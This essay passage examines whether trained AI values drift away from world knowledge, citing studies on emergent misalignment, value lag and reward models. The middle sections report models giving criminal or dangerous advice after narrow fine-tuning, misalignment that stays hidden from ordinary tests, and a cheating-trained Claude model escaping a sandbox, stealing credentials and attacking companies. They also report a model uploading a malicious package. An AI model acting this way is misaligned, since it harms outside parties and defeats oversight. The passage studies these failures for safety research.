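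Jiang and colleagues didn't investigate whether the axis comes from pretraining or post-training. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) report in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* that a similar axis exists before reinforcement learning. They trained models to find rewards in a maze made of emotionally neutral symbols and extracted directions linked to reward and punishment. Steering with the punishment direction produced uncertainty, refusals and constant backtracking, even in models that had never been trained on the maze. This suggests that reinforcement learning uses a sense the model already has of how things are going. Again, the evidence fits the view that values build on earlier learning better than the view that values and world knowledge are learned together.

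### How training one value affects others

If values share representations, training one should affect others, and the pattern should be partly predictable from the inside of the network. A 2026 research note, *may research note: mapping the space of LLM values*, tested this with nine rules drawn from AI developers' published guidelines, such as not telling white lies and not using stereotypes. Its authors trained a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on each rule and measured how well every copy followed all nine. They scored the effect of training on rule i on rule j as

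M(i, j) = (a(i, j) − a(∅, j)) / (1 − a(∅, j))

where a(i, j) is how often the copy trained on rule i put rule j first, and a(∅, j) is how often the original model did. If the original followed a rule 40 percent of the time and a copy trained on another rule followed it 70 percent of the time, M is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. The copy has closed half the remaining gap.

The researchers then found a persona vector for each rule in the original model and measured how similar the vectors were. The similarities had a rank correlation of about 0.32 with the effects in M. Repeating the training on a different model gave a correlation of about 0.63, which they treated as a realistic ceiling. Squaring the correlations shows that they account for roughly 10 percent and 40 percent of the variation in rank.

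The note gives gradualists modest support. The layout of the network before training helps predict how a change in one value will spread, and does so better than the wording of the rules. But most of the spread remains unexplained, and the study had only 72 pairs of rules. It also examined only how values relate to one another, and a cluster of values could be tightly connected to each other but poorly connected to the model's knowledge of physics or people.

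### When training adds only an offset

Some training seems to leave the existing network largely unchanged and add something on top of it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that had each been trained on something narrow, such as false facts about baking or a fondness for cats. Six had been trained on bad advice and had become misaligned more generally. The researchers gave each model and its original version the same unrelated web text, then took the difference between their activations over the first five tokens.

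The average difference revealed what the extra training had been about. A model steered with it could respond to a request for a joke with text about baking. An AI agent with access to these results identified the broad purpose of the training in 91 percent of cases, compared with 39 percent for an agent that could only chat with the models.

The two-unit network shows why a constant offset would be a poor way to hold a value. If training adds the same offset δ to every pattern h, the network's value for an answer becomes

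w·(h + δ) = w·h + w·δ

The last term is the same for every answer, so it favors honest and dishonest ones equally. It doesn't depend on the model's concept of honesty, so it wouldn't change if that concept did. Large networks are more complicated because later layers can respond to the offset differently in different contexts. Still, a value learned mainly through an offset is much less connected to the model's knowledge than gradualists suppose.

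Minder and colleagues tested the offset's effect in three models by replacing that part of the activity with the original model's. All three became worse at predicting the text they had trained on, and two became better at predicting unrelated text. The offset looked like overfitting. Every training document shared a subject, so the model could reduce its loss by always favoring that subject in its predictions.

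This is strong evidence for the critics' side when training is narrow, but much weaker evidence about the post-training of a commercial chatbot, which uses far more varied data. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 narrow ones substantially weakened the traces, and the broad training used to produce chatbots left few or none. The lack of a constant offset doesn't show that a chatbot's values are interwoven with its knowledge, since training could add something separate that is harder to detect. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that, as of 2026, researchers still don't know the main trade-offs in how character training affects a model, or exactly how to study it.

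## Whether many small updates keep values close to where they began

Gradualists also assume that training changes a network in small steps. This could mean that each update changes the weights only slightly, that each update changes behavior only slightly, or that values end training close to where they began. Developers choose the size of the updates, so the weights change slowly more or less by design. But a small change in the weights can have a large effect on behavior, and many small changes in behavior can add up to a large one.

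### How small steps add up

Suppose a network's score for an action is the sum of a million weights, and one update raises each of them by 0.00001. The usual measure of distance in weight space is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which here is 0.01, but the score rises by 10. If the update had raised some weights and lowered others at random, the score would typically have moved by about 0.01. Gradient updates aren't random, so their effects can add up. Developers choose step sizes that keep the loss stable, but the loss only measures behavior on the training data.

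A tiny change in scores can also change which action an agent takes. Suppose an agent always takes the higher-scoring of two options, and it scores reporting its own mistake at 1.001 and keeping quiet at 1.000. An update that lowers the score for reporting by 0.002 makes the agent keep quiet every time. If the agent instead sampled from a softmax over the two scores, its chance of reporting would fall only from 50.025 to 49.975 percent.

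Chatbots usually choose their words at random in this way, which smooths out such jumps. But long tasks can magnify small changes again. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions and its chance of a serious misstep at each one rises from 0.01 to 0.1 percent, its chance of at least one serious misstep rises from about 10 to 63 percent.

Suppose every update changes behavior only slightly, moving some quantity by 0.01. After 10,000 updates, the quantity has moved by 100 if they all pushed the same way. If their directions were random, it has typically moved by about 1, because random steps mostly cancel out and their total grows only with the square root of their number.

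Real training probably falls in between. If 5 percent of each step consistently favors one direction, a single update would look mostly like noise, but the steady part overtakes the random part after about 400 updates and adds up to 5 after 10,000. A flaw in the reward could easily produce such a push, since it favors the same mistake every time the mistake comes up.

Developers can limit the total change directly. In a common form of reinforcement learning that Bhatia and colleagues describe, the model learns to maximize

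r(x, y) − β·D

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, D measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and β sets the cost of moving.

D is an average over prompts, so a serious change can add very little to it if the change affects few prompts. Suppose a model's chance of accepting a bribe rises from 0.1 to 99 percent, but only one conversation in a million includes an offer. This adds about 0.000007 to D. If the model's chance of opening any answer with one word instead of another rises from 50 to 51 percent, that adds 0.0002, about thirty times as much.

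### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a case in which small updates changed a model's conduct far more than its training data would suggest. They *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples was a programming request answered with insecure code that the user hadn't asked for. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not behave this way. Betley and colleagues called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

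The extent of emergent misalignment depends heavily on the model and the data. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a test of nine open models in which training on insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers only from 0.07 to 0.68 percent. By contrast, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time while remaining coherent. Turner and colleagues also produced the effect with a rank-one update, the simplest kind, to just one weight matrix. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, such an update has only 10,000 adjustable numbers.

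Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got similar results by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers had a similar effect on another model.

To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the training. One component that had become more active normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" component made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their bad behavior. OpenAI's later study *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that other components had become less active and that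 reactivating some of them could also restore good behavior.

This suggests why the small updates add up. A model can make bad advice more likely by acting more like a character who would give it, so nearly every training example pushes it toward that character. The model also picks up the character's other traits, as the persona selection theory would predict.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment generally grew as the loss on the narrow training data fell. They varied how the size of the updates changed during training, but found no model that learned the narrow task equally well with meaningfully less broad misalignment. They also discuss a rival explanation, that fine-tuning partly erases the model's earlier safety training and lets older habits return, though both processes could be at work.

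Emergent misalignment doesn't require any single update to have a large effect. Turner and colleagues reported a sharp turn in the direction of the weight changes during training. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for such turns while repeatedly misaligning and realigning a model, and found that the turns didn't consistently coincide with changes in behavior. So emergent misalignment is only weak evidence against the claim that each update changes behavior slightly, but strong evidence against the claim that small updates keep a model's values close to where they began.

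### Steady changes that answers can hide

A model's answers can also stay the same for a long time while its dispositions are changing. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions each, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Kaplan then tested the copies both with and without letting them write out their reasoning before answering. One set of questions tested whether a copy would turn down resources or influence its task didn't need. The table shows how much less often each copy gave the good answer than a copy trained only on correct advice.

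| Harmful share of training answers | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 points | −5 points |
| 50% | −1 point | −15 points |
| 75% | −1 point | −30 points |
| 90% | −9 points | −36 points |
| 100% | −12 points | −43 points |

With reasoning on, the model seemed to resist the harmful data until that data made up most of the training set. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily less aligned answers as the share of harmful data grew. Readings of the model's internal activity also changed steadily. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so it wasn't a cover for bad intentions. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler seemed to hide roughly half as much of the change as the reasoning did.

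Kaplan varied the data, not the length of training, so the table doesn't follow a single model over time. But it shows how a steady change inside a network can appear as a sudden one in its answers. The steady internal readings are somewhat encouraging for gradualists, since they might give developers a warning. Wang and colleagues found such a warning too. The toxic persona component became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, while misaligned answers didn't appear until the share reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code.

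### How easily training reverses the damage

Wang and colleagues then retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code. After 35 updates of four examples each, its rate of misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1 percent. Retraining on correct health advice instead left a rate of 0.5 percent, although that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a broader test on three open models, in which a second round of fine-tuning on good data left few misaligned answers for most combinations of bad and good training sets.

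Gradualists would expect results like these, in which small corrections undo small changes. But some of the recovery may be superficial. When Rao and colleagues first retrained a misaligned model on safe financial advice, 40 examples appeared to fix it, and it stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

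Recovery also depends on how the bad training changed the model. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) examined a method that restores an ability the bad training has damaged. The method reduced misalignment after training on two of the datasets but had no effect after training on bad medical advice, which had improved the ability.

Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment that ordinary tests missed. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. Afterward, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When they asked it to answer in the form of a Python string, which resembled the insecure code data, 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate on the usual questions.

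That rate is still low, and the additional training clearly helped. Mixing good and bad examples in the same training set hid far more misalignment. When insecure code made up 90 percent of the training set, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time under ordinary conditions, but 25 percent of the time when asked to answer as a Python string. On some questions, misalignment appeared abruptly once the share of insecure code passed a threshold.

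### Reinforcement learning for good behavior

If training a model on one kind of bad behavior can lead to many others, training it on good behavior might have a similarly broad effect. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They described fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and used a language model to generate realistic situations that called for each trait in twelve fields, including health, law and engineering. Conversations based on these situations made up 5 percent of one model's reinforcement learning data, with rewards for showing the traits. A comparison model received the same amount of training on standard data only.

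The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Its gains were statistically significant on 30 evaluations and its losses on 3. In a harder test, the researchers trained a model only on conversations about health, and it did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On one set of impossible programming tasks, that model's score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

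The rewards seem to have caused the improvement. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant gains on the ten evaluations they checked. Part of the change was greater caution, since the model trained on the traits refused 2.7 percent of everyday requests, while the comparison model refused 1.5 percent. But the model trained on the traits still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

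Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the good behavior. First, they told the models to act as a careless medical adviser. Across five health evaluations scored from 0 to 1, the comparison model's average fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the average of the model trained on the traits fell only from 0.46 to 0.34. Then they fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, this time comparing the model trained on the traits with a version from before reinforcement learning.

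| Evaluation | Loss for the version before reinforcement learning | Loss for the model trained on the traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's published rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The model trained on the traits still learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less to the rest of its behavior. This is encouraging for gradualists because it suggests that training can make good values hard to dislodge. But the trait rewards may not have been responsible. The researchers acknowledge that any large amount of reinforcement learning might make a model's existing behavior harder to change. If so, it could entrench bad dispositions just as firmly.

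A small share of the study's training data changed behavior in many areas, so the study is also not evidence that small updates leave values unchanged. The change was an improvement because training rewarded good conduct.

### When training rewards cheating

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic ran, in effect, the opposite experiment. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, they continued the reinforcement learning of a large Claude model on 80 training tasks that they knew it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat and also behaved worse elsewhere. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. The starting model never made an unauthorized attack.

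The new model looked well behaved in evaluations with no obvious grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no evidence that its goals included self-preservation or sabotaging research. Its values may have changed only narrowly, toward getting a high score by any means. But ordinary training updates still led it to attack a company's servers, which is far from where it began.

Reinforcement learning may also have no natural limit on how much it changes a model in total. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that the drift in a model's language has a finite upper bound when the model learns from example answers, but no such bound when it learns from rewards for answers that a program can check. In the second case, the paper also proves, restricting the drift means restricting the expected reward. In its experiments, copies of the same model trained on the same new task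 with different random seeds became less able to understand one another. The proofs concern language, not values, but they don't support the idea that reinforcement learning will keep a model near its starting point without added restrictions.

### New generations of models

When developers train a new model from scratch, as they often do for a new generation, no series of updates connects it to the older one. If the two models have similar values, it is because their data, instructions and rewards were similar, not because each update was small.

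Even the distance between the two sets of weights is a poor measure of how much the models' values differ. In the two-unit network, one version might encode honesty as (1, 0) and another as (0, 1), each with matching weights. Both give honesty a value of 1, although their weights are about 1.4 apart. Developers therefore have to compare what the models do.

Such comparisons show changes in both directions. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that OpenAI's models improved on the beneficial traits from o3 to GPT-5 and again to GPT-5.5. A model can also change while keeping the same name. Kaplan cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful conduct in long conversations had reversed.

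Training a new model from scratch lets a developer discard whatever drift the old model had accumulated. But some of that drift may return if the old model writes or selects training data for the new one.

### Catching drift in time

Gradualists can accept that drift happens and reply that slow drift gives developers time to see it and correct it. Even a weak correction can limit a constant push if it is applied reliably. In the earlier calculation, 10,000 updates that all pushed the same way moved a quantity by 100. If training also removed 1 percent of the accumulated error after every update, the quantity would settle about 1 from its starting point, where each correction cancels the next push.

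But the developer has to be able to measure the error. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, Kaplan could reliably detect a change of about 3 percentage points in Qwen when its reasoning was turned on. Precision improves only with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a change of 1 point would take about 270 questions. A developer who used the smaller test to compare each version only with the one before it could miss a loss of 1 point every time, and after ten such losses the model would be 10 points worse. Comparing every version with the same early one would reveal the trend much sooner.

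The test must also cover the conditions in which the drift appears. Kaplan's model seemed fine until someone turned off its reasoning, GPT-4o until someone asked for a Python string, and the cheating Claude model seemed fine when there was no grader. Internal readings may help, but Wang and colleagues point out that they already knew which misbehavior to look for. Even a perfect measurement is useful only while the people or systems that provide feedback can still judge which behavior is good.

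Anthropic's 2026 review of four security incidents shows how the reply can both work and fail in practice. Claude models broke into real systems during tests meant to be isolated from the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In a simulation of that test that Anthropic built afterward, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced the kind of biased reasoning behind the incident. So correction seems to have helped, but not enough. Anthropic's tests before release also hadn't revealed that Mythos 5 had a problem this serious, and the company discovered the break-ins only later, by searching records of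 past tests.

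## Value estimates that fall behind the world model

Even reliable correction takes time, and until it happens an agent acts on values that fit an older world model. *Value lag* is the gap that opens when the world model changes faster than training corrects the values that depend on it. Researchers have measured something similar in model-based reinforcement learning, where agents keep their predictions about the world separate from their estimates of future reward. This separation lets experimenters detect when an agent's predictions are right but its reward estimates are out of date.

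A value function only forecasts reward, so an outdated one isn't the same as a bad set of values. But it produces the failure that critics of gradualism worry about, in which an agent's choices don't yet reflect something it has learned.

### How a model-based agent chooses

A model-based agent has four parts. Its world model predicts which state will follow an action, its reward model predicts the reward for that step, and its value function stores V, the estimate of later reward. The planner combines them to score each action a in state s:

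score(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward and p̂ is the predicted probability of each next state s′. The discount factor γ, just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest score. It can also store that score as its new V(s), the planning update that Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) use in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes planning at the moment of decision from planning in the background, which improves the stored estimates between decisions.

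Stored values save a lot of computation. An agent with ten possible actions at each step would have to compare 10²⁰ sequences to look 20 steps ahead. With a value function V, it can look one step ahead and use V to estimate the rest. But V comes from earlier planning, so it doesn't automatically change when the world model or the reward model does.

Suppose a corridor has five squares and an exit at each end. The left exit gives a reward of 4, the right exit gives 2, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent that enters square 1 can only leave by the left exit. At first the best plan from every square is to go left. Then the left exit's reward drops to 1, and the agent discovers this while in square 1. Its reward model is now correct everywhere, but its value function is correct only for square 1. In the table, a sweep means that the planner recalculates every square's value once, using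 its neighbors' previous values.

| Stored value | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 4 | 3.60 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 2.62 |
| When the agent learns the new reward | 1 | 3.60 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 2.62 |
| After 3 sweeps | 1 | 2.36 | 2.62 | 2.36 | 2.62 |
| After 6 sweeps | 1 | 1.91 | 1.72 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| After 9 sweeps (correct) | 1 | 1.46 | 1.62 | 1.80 | 2.00 |

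Without any sweeps, the agent would walk back and forth between squares 2 and 3 forever. In square 2 it turns right because it has learned that square 1 is now worth little. In square 3 it turns left because it still has the old, high value for square 2. Replanning fixes this slowly because the planner calculates each stale value from another stale value. The agent in square 3 doesn't prefer to go right until after the seventh sweep. But the sweeps require no new experience, since the agent had already learned everything it needed.

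### How large the lag becomes

The two-unit network, in which the pattern for honesty turned by 1° at a time, gives a simple estimate of the lag. Earlier, one update restored the value completely. Suppose instead that the pattern turns by an angle d at each step, and that training then removes only a fraction α of the angle between the pattern and the weights. If L is the lag just after a turn, the next one is

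L ← (1 − α)L + d

The lag levels off at L = d/α, where each correction cancels the next turn. Starting from zero, the lag after n turns is (d/α)(1 − (1 − α)ⁿ). If the length of the weight vector stays constant, honesty's value is the cosine of the lag, where 1 is the correct value.

| Share of the error that training removes | Lag after 90 turns of 1° | Value of honesty | Eventual lag |
|---|---|---|---|
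| All of it | 1° | 0.9998 | 1° |
| 10% | 10° | 0.985 | 10° |
| 1% | About 60° | About 0.5 | 100° |
| None | 90° | 0 | No limit |

At 10 percent, the value stays close to correct however long the pattern keeps turning. At 1 percent, it falls by half within 90 turns and eventually becomes slightly negative, because the lag passes 90°. If the pattern stopped turning after 90 steps, training would need about 180 more corrections to reduce the lag from 60° to 10°.

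If d and α both fall by half, the lag stays the same. Gradualists therefore need the world model to change slowly *relative to the rate of correction*, α, which can be very small for a value that training seldom tests.

### Agents that kept going to the wrong goal

The corridor is a small version of Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), a test that van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues introduced in *The LoCA Regret* (2020). An agent first trains in an environment where one goal gives a reward of 4 and another gives 2. The researchers then cut the first goal's reward to 1 and confine the agent to the area around that goal. Finally, they start the agent midway between the goals and measure how much more training it needs before it reliably heads for the one with a reward of 2.

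In a task about getting an underpowered car up a hill, MuZero, a DeepMind agent that had set records on Atari games, lost the equivalent of 2,240 training steps at its best setting. A simple method with no world model lost 7,300, and an ideal model-based agent would lose none. So MuZero's model helped, but its behavior still lagged.

This matters for gradualists because MuZero comes close to their description of joint learning. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, training makes the model's predictions match observed rewards, value targets and the improved choices that its search finds. The model doesn't predict the next image. One training process therefore shapes both its world model and its value estimates, but a discovery in one place won't necessarily update the values of other places.

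Van Seijen and colleagues found a possible reason in a second experiment, which compared simple agents whose models predicted either one step or five steps ahead. The five-step model learned a new task faster from scratch, but in the LoCA test it lost 34,770 steps, compared with 1,680 for the one-step model. Where the agent will be in five steps depends on how it behaves, so the five-step model's predictions depended on the old goal. When what is worth pursuing changes for such an agent, its world model becomes outdated too.

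Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn a world model from images and plan with it. Each controlled a two-part mechanical arm that could reach either of two targets, and neither adapted when the reward at the first target was reduced. Both agents learn from a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience. When the buffer still held old experience, DreamerV2 kept overestimating the reduced reward. When the researchers cleared the buffer and refilled it with a few random episodes from around the first target, DreamerV2 learned that reward correctly but forgot the rewards everywhere else.

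Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) measured the overestimate in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*. With a large buffer, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 for the target whose reward had dropped from 4 to 1. That is the average of the two rewards, as one would expect from an even mixture of old and new experience. In general, if a share s of the experience with that target is old, the average is 1 + 3s. This exceeds 2, the reward for the other target, whenever more than a third of that experience is old. An agent could therefore see the new reward many times and still prefer the wrong target.

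They solved this by deleting old experience only when it was close to new experience. The agent then forgot the first target's old reward but remembered the rest. Its prediction fell to about 1, and both DreamerV2 and PlaNet performed nearly as well as possible, so the lag was not permanent in these agents. But the method relied on a measure of which situations are close together, which an ontological crisis would disrupt. The measure was learned at the start and then fixed, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues note that it would need updating if the way the environment works also changed.

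### What newer agents do

More recent agents still lag, although much of the recent work studies changes in how the world works rather than in reward. In *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026) trained DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, to make a simulated robot walk. They then weakened the robot's motors and compared ways of choosing which experience to keep. They averaged each method's scores over the 90,000 simulation frames after the change and across five runs.

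| Change | Keep everything | Keep the latest 10,000 steps | Keep a varied sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors permanently at half strength | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor permanently disabled | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Strength alternates between full and half | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Forgetting hurt when the old conditions came back. When the change was permanent, forgetting still hurt if the change was small, and began to help only when the motors had lost between 40 and 50 percent of their strength. Yang and colleagues explain this with an estimation problem. Suppose an agent has 100 old and 100 new measurements of some quantity, each with a noise variance of 1. The old measurements should get half the weight if the quantity hasn't changed, a third if it has moved by 0.1, and about 1 percent if it has moved by 1.

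A high α reduces the lag but makes an agent quick to discard what it learned earlier, including things that will matter again. The right α depends on whether the old conditions will return, which the agent may have no way to know.

Large changes may also take longer to absorb than the lag formula implies. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that a DreamerV3 agent needed about 40,000 steps to adapt from a simulated car to a real one, but only 10,000 to adapt to a single change in the real car. The paper describes the time needed as proportional to the size of the change. If training removed a fixed share of the remaining error at each step, a change four times as large would add only a fixed number of steps, about 13 if the share were 10 percent. The experiments did not include changes in reward, which the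 paper leaves to future work.

The most direct test of co-adaptation among these studies is Nijjer's *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026). It tested DreamerV3, an agent whose *actor* chooses actions and learns from imagined experience that the world model generates. The actor is the closest thing in this agent to learned values, because it disposes the agent toward some actions over others. Nijjer trained the agent on one small grid puzzle, froze the actor, and let the world model keep learning from a second puzzle. In three runs, the agent's score on the first puzzle fell from about 0.96 to 0, 0 and 0.07. The second round of training had changed the representations that the frozen actor relied on.

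That result is consistent with the two-unit network, but it is not quite an ontological crisis. The world model had no old experience to train on, so it was forgetting the first puzzle rather than learning a better way to represent it.

Nijjer also trained agents on four puzzles in a row with nothing frozen and all the old experience kept. This time the world model retained what it had learned. On the second puzzle, the hardest to retain, the reward model still distinguished success from failure as well as it had right after the agent learned the puzzle, and the value estimates stayed high. Both had kept up with representations that were still changing. But the actor had lost much of its skill at that puzzle, scoring 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25.

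This is mixed evidence for gradualists. Parts of the agent adjusted together, as gradualists would expect, but the actor fell behind even though it was training too, on imagined experience that still carried the right rewards. The method of learning also mattered. When Nijjer froze the world model and retrained the actor by ordinary reinforcement learning on imagined attempts, the actor did not recover the skill in any of the three runs. When the actor instead imitated the best quarter of those attempts, it recovered the skill in all three, within 7,500 updates and without any new experience. Regular practice of this kind during training also preserved all the skills in sequences of four and eight puzzles.

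An agent can therefore use its own knowledge to repair dispositions that have worsened, as long as its estimates of reward are still right. Nijjer ran each experiment only three times. The agents' world models had only 17 million parameters, so larger agents may behave differently.

Some designers now plan for this lag. The agent in *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) first learns to predict states, then trains its value function on real experience while the world model and the actor stay fixed. The value function guides the agent's choices only after this training. According to the paper, the value function is trained this way because learning to predict a state doesn't yet establish how much future reward that state will bring.

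World models are getting quicker to adapt. In *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Palafox and Fridovich-Keil (2026) train a second network to make small adjustments to a world model from a few seconds of data. Their method beat slower gradient-based adaptation in tests with varied physics, robot bodies and rewards, though the new environments had to come from a known family. An agent that plans afresh with the adjusted model can benefit immediately, but an agent that relies on stored values has a larger d, so its lag grows unless α rises too.

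### Habits in mice and people

Psychologists studied stale values long before these agents existed. In the classic experiment, an animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food less desirable, for instance by letting the animal eat its fill. An animal that works out the consequences of pressing should then press less, while one that acts from habit should keep pressing as before.

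Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this with 27 mice in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*. The mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After basic training, one group practiced for two more days on the final reward schedule and the other for seven. Before a test, each mouse drank freely for 45 minutes, either the flavor it had worked for or the other one. The test gave no drinks, so the mice couldn't learn anything new from pressing. The briefly trained mice pressed less after drinking their fill of the flavor they had worked for. The heavily trained mice pressed about as much either way. When the researchers suppressed activity in a brain region involved in habits, the heavily trained mice's pressing again depended on which flavor they had just drunk, so they had apparently not lost the knowledge they needed.

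More training thus made behavior less responsive to a change in the outcome's value. This is a problem for the view that long training keeps values current, though a habit that resists change may also protect a good value. As Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) discuss in *The evaluation of devaluation*, a deliberate action can look like a habit in this test if the experimenter doesn't make the outcome undesirable enough.

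People can update distant values without revisiting the starting point, but not equally well after every kind of change. In one part of *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026), 130 light drinkers searched a virtual apartment for hidden cash and learned which of four paths paid best. They then started partway along the paths for nine rounds and found that either a reward or the connections between places had changed. When they returned to the beginning, they often switched to the new best path if a reward had changed. If the connections had changed, they switched no more often than in a control condition where the best path had not changed.

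One explanation is that people store a *successor representation*, a table M of how often each place leads to every other place, with later visits counting for less. In *Reward Bases*, the value of a place x is V(x) = Σ M(x, y)·r(y), where r(y) is the reward at place y. The new value can be computed immediately from the same table when a reward changes, but the table is out of date when a connection changes. In the corridor, an agent with a table built from its old habit of going left would immediately reduce its value for square 3 to 0.81. But it would still go left, because its table contains no visits to the right exit.

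The participants did better than that agent, since they could switch to a reward in a place they had rarely visited. Musial and colleagues think the participants may have built their tables by exploring every path early on. They may also have learned about rewards faster than about connections. In either case, they updated their choices less well when the structure of their world changed than when a reward did, and a change of structure more closely resembles an ontological crisis. However, nine rounds of an online game are weak evidence about moral values.

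People may also correct stale values while they rest. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018) scanned the brains of 24 people who played thieves searching buildings for money. The amounts in some rooms changed while the players could not visit the entrance. Players were more likely to choose a better route later if their brain activity during breaks showed more signs of replaying the entrance. This is a correlation, but it fits with background planning, which fixed the corridor agent's values without new experience.

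### Reward models that go out of date

Language models have a similar problem, although most don't plan with a separate value function. Developers train a reward model on answers from one version of a language model, then use it to train later versions. As the language model changes, it writes answers unlike any that the reward model learned from.

Suppose raters give an answer of x hundred words a score of 4x − x², so the ideal length is 200 words. The old model's answers range evenly from 0 to 200 words, and the reward model can only fit a straight line. The best line rises by 2 points for every hundred words, so training against it keeps lengthening answers well past the ideal. More ratings of the old model's answers wouldn't help, because the best line would stay the same. But if the developers collected new ratings once the answers ranged evenly from 100 to 300 words, the best line would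 be flat and the pressure toward longer answers would stop.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same point more generally. If a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, the best fit depends on which answers it was trained on. Training may then fail to find the best language model, even with unlimited ratings and practice. The remedy is to keep updating the reward model. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tested this on a task where a language model had to comply with some requests and refuse others. After each round of training, the researchers adapted the reward model to the language model's latest answers, and the language model improved faster than with a fixed reward model.

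A reward model doesn't always become inaccurate quickly as the model it trains changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the language model Qwen3-1.7B trained for 100 steps against a judge that estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared the judge's estimates with an answer key on all 25,600 answers. On average, the judge scored answers 0.04 to 0.06 below their true accuracy throughout, and the language model never learned to get inflated scores. This is good evidence that a well-calibrated reward can stay accurate as a model changes, at least in a short run on questions with definite answers. Without an answer key, developers have a harder time noticing that scores have drifted. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends watching for answers that score unusually high but do poorly on independent checks.

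### What more computation can't repair

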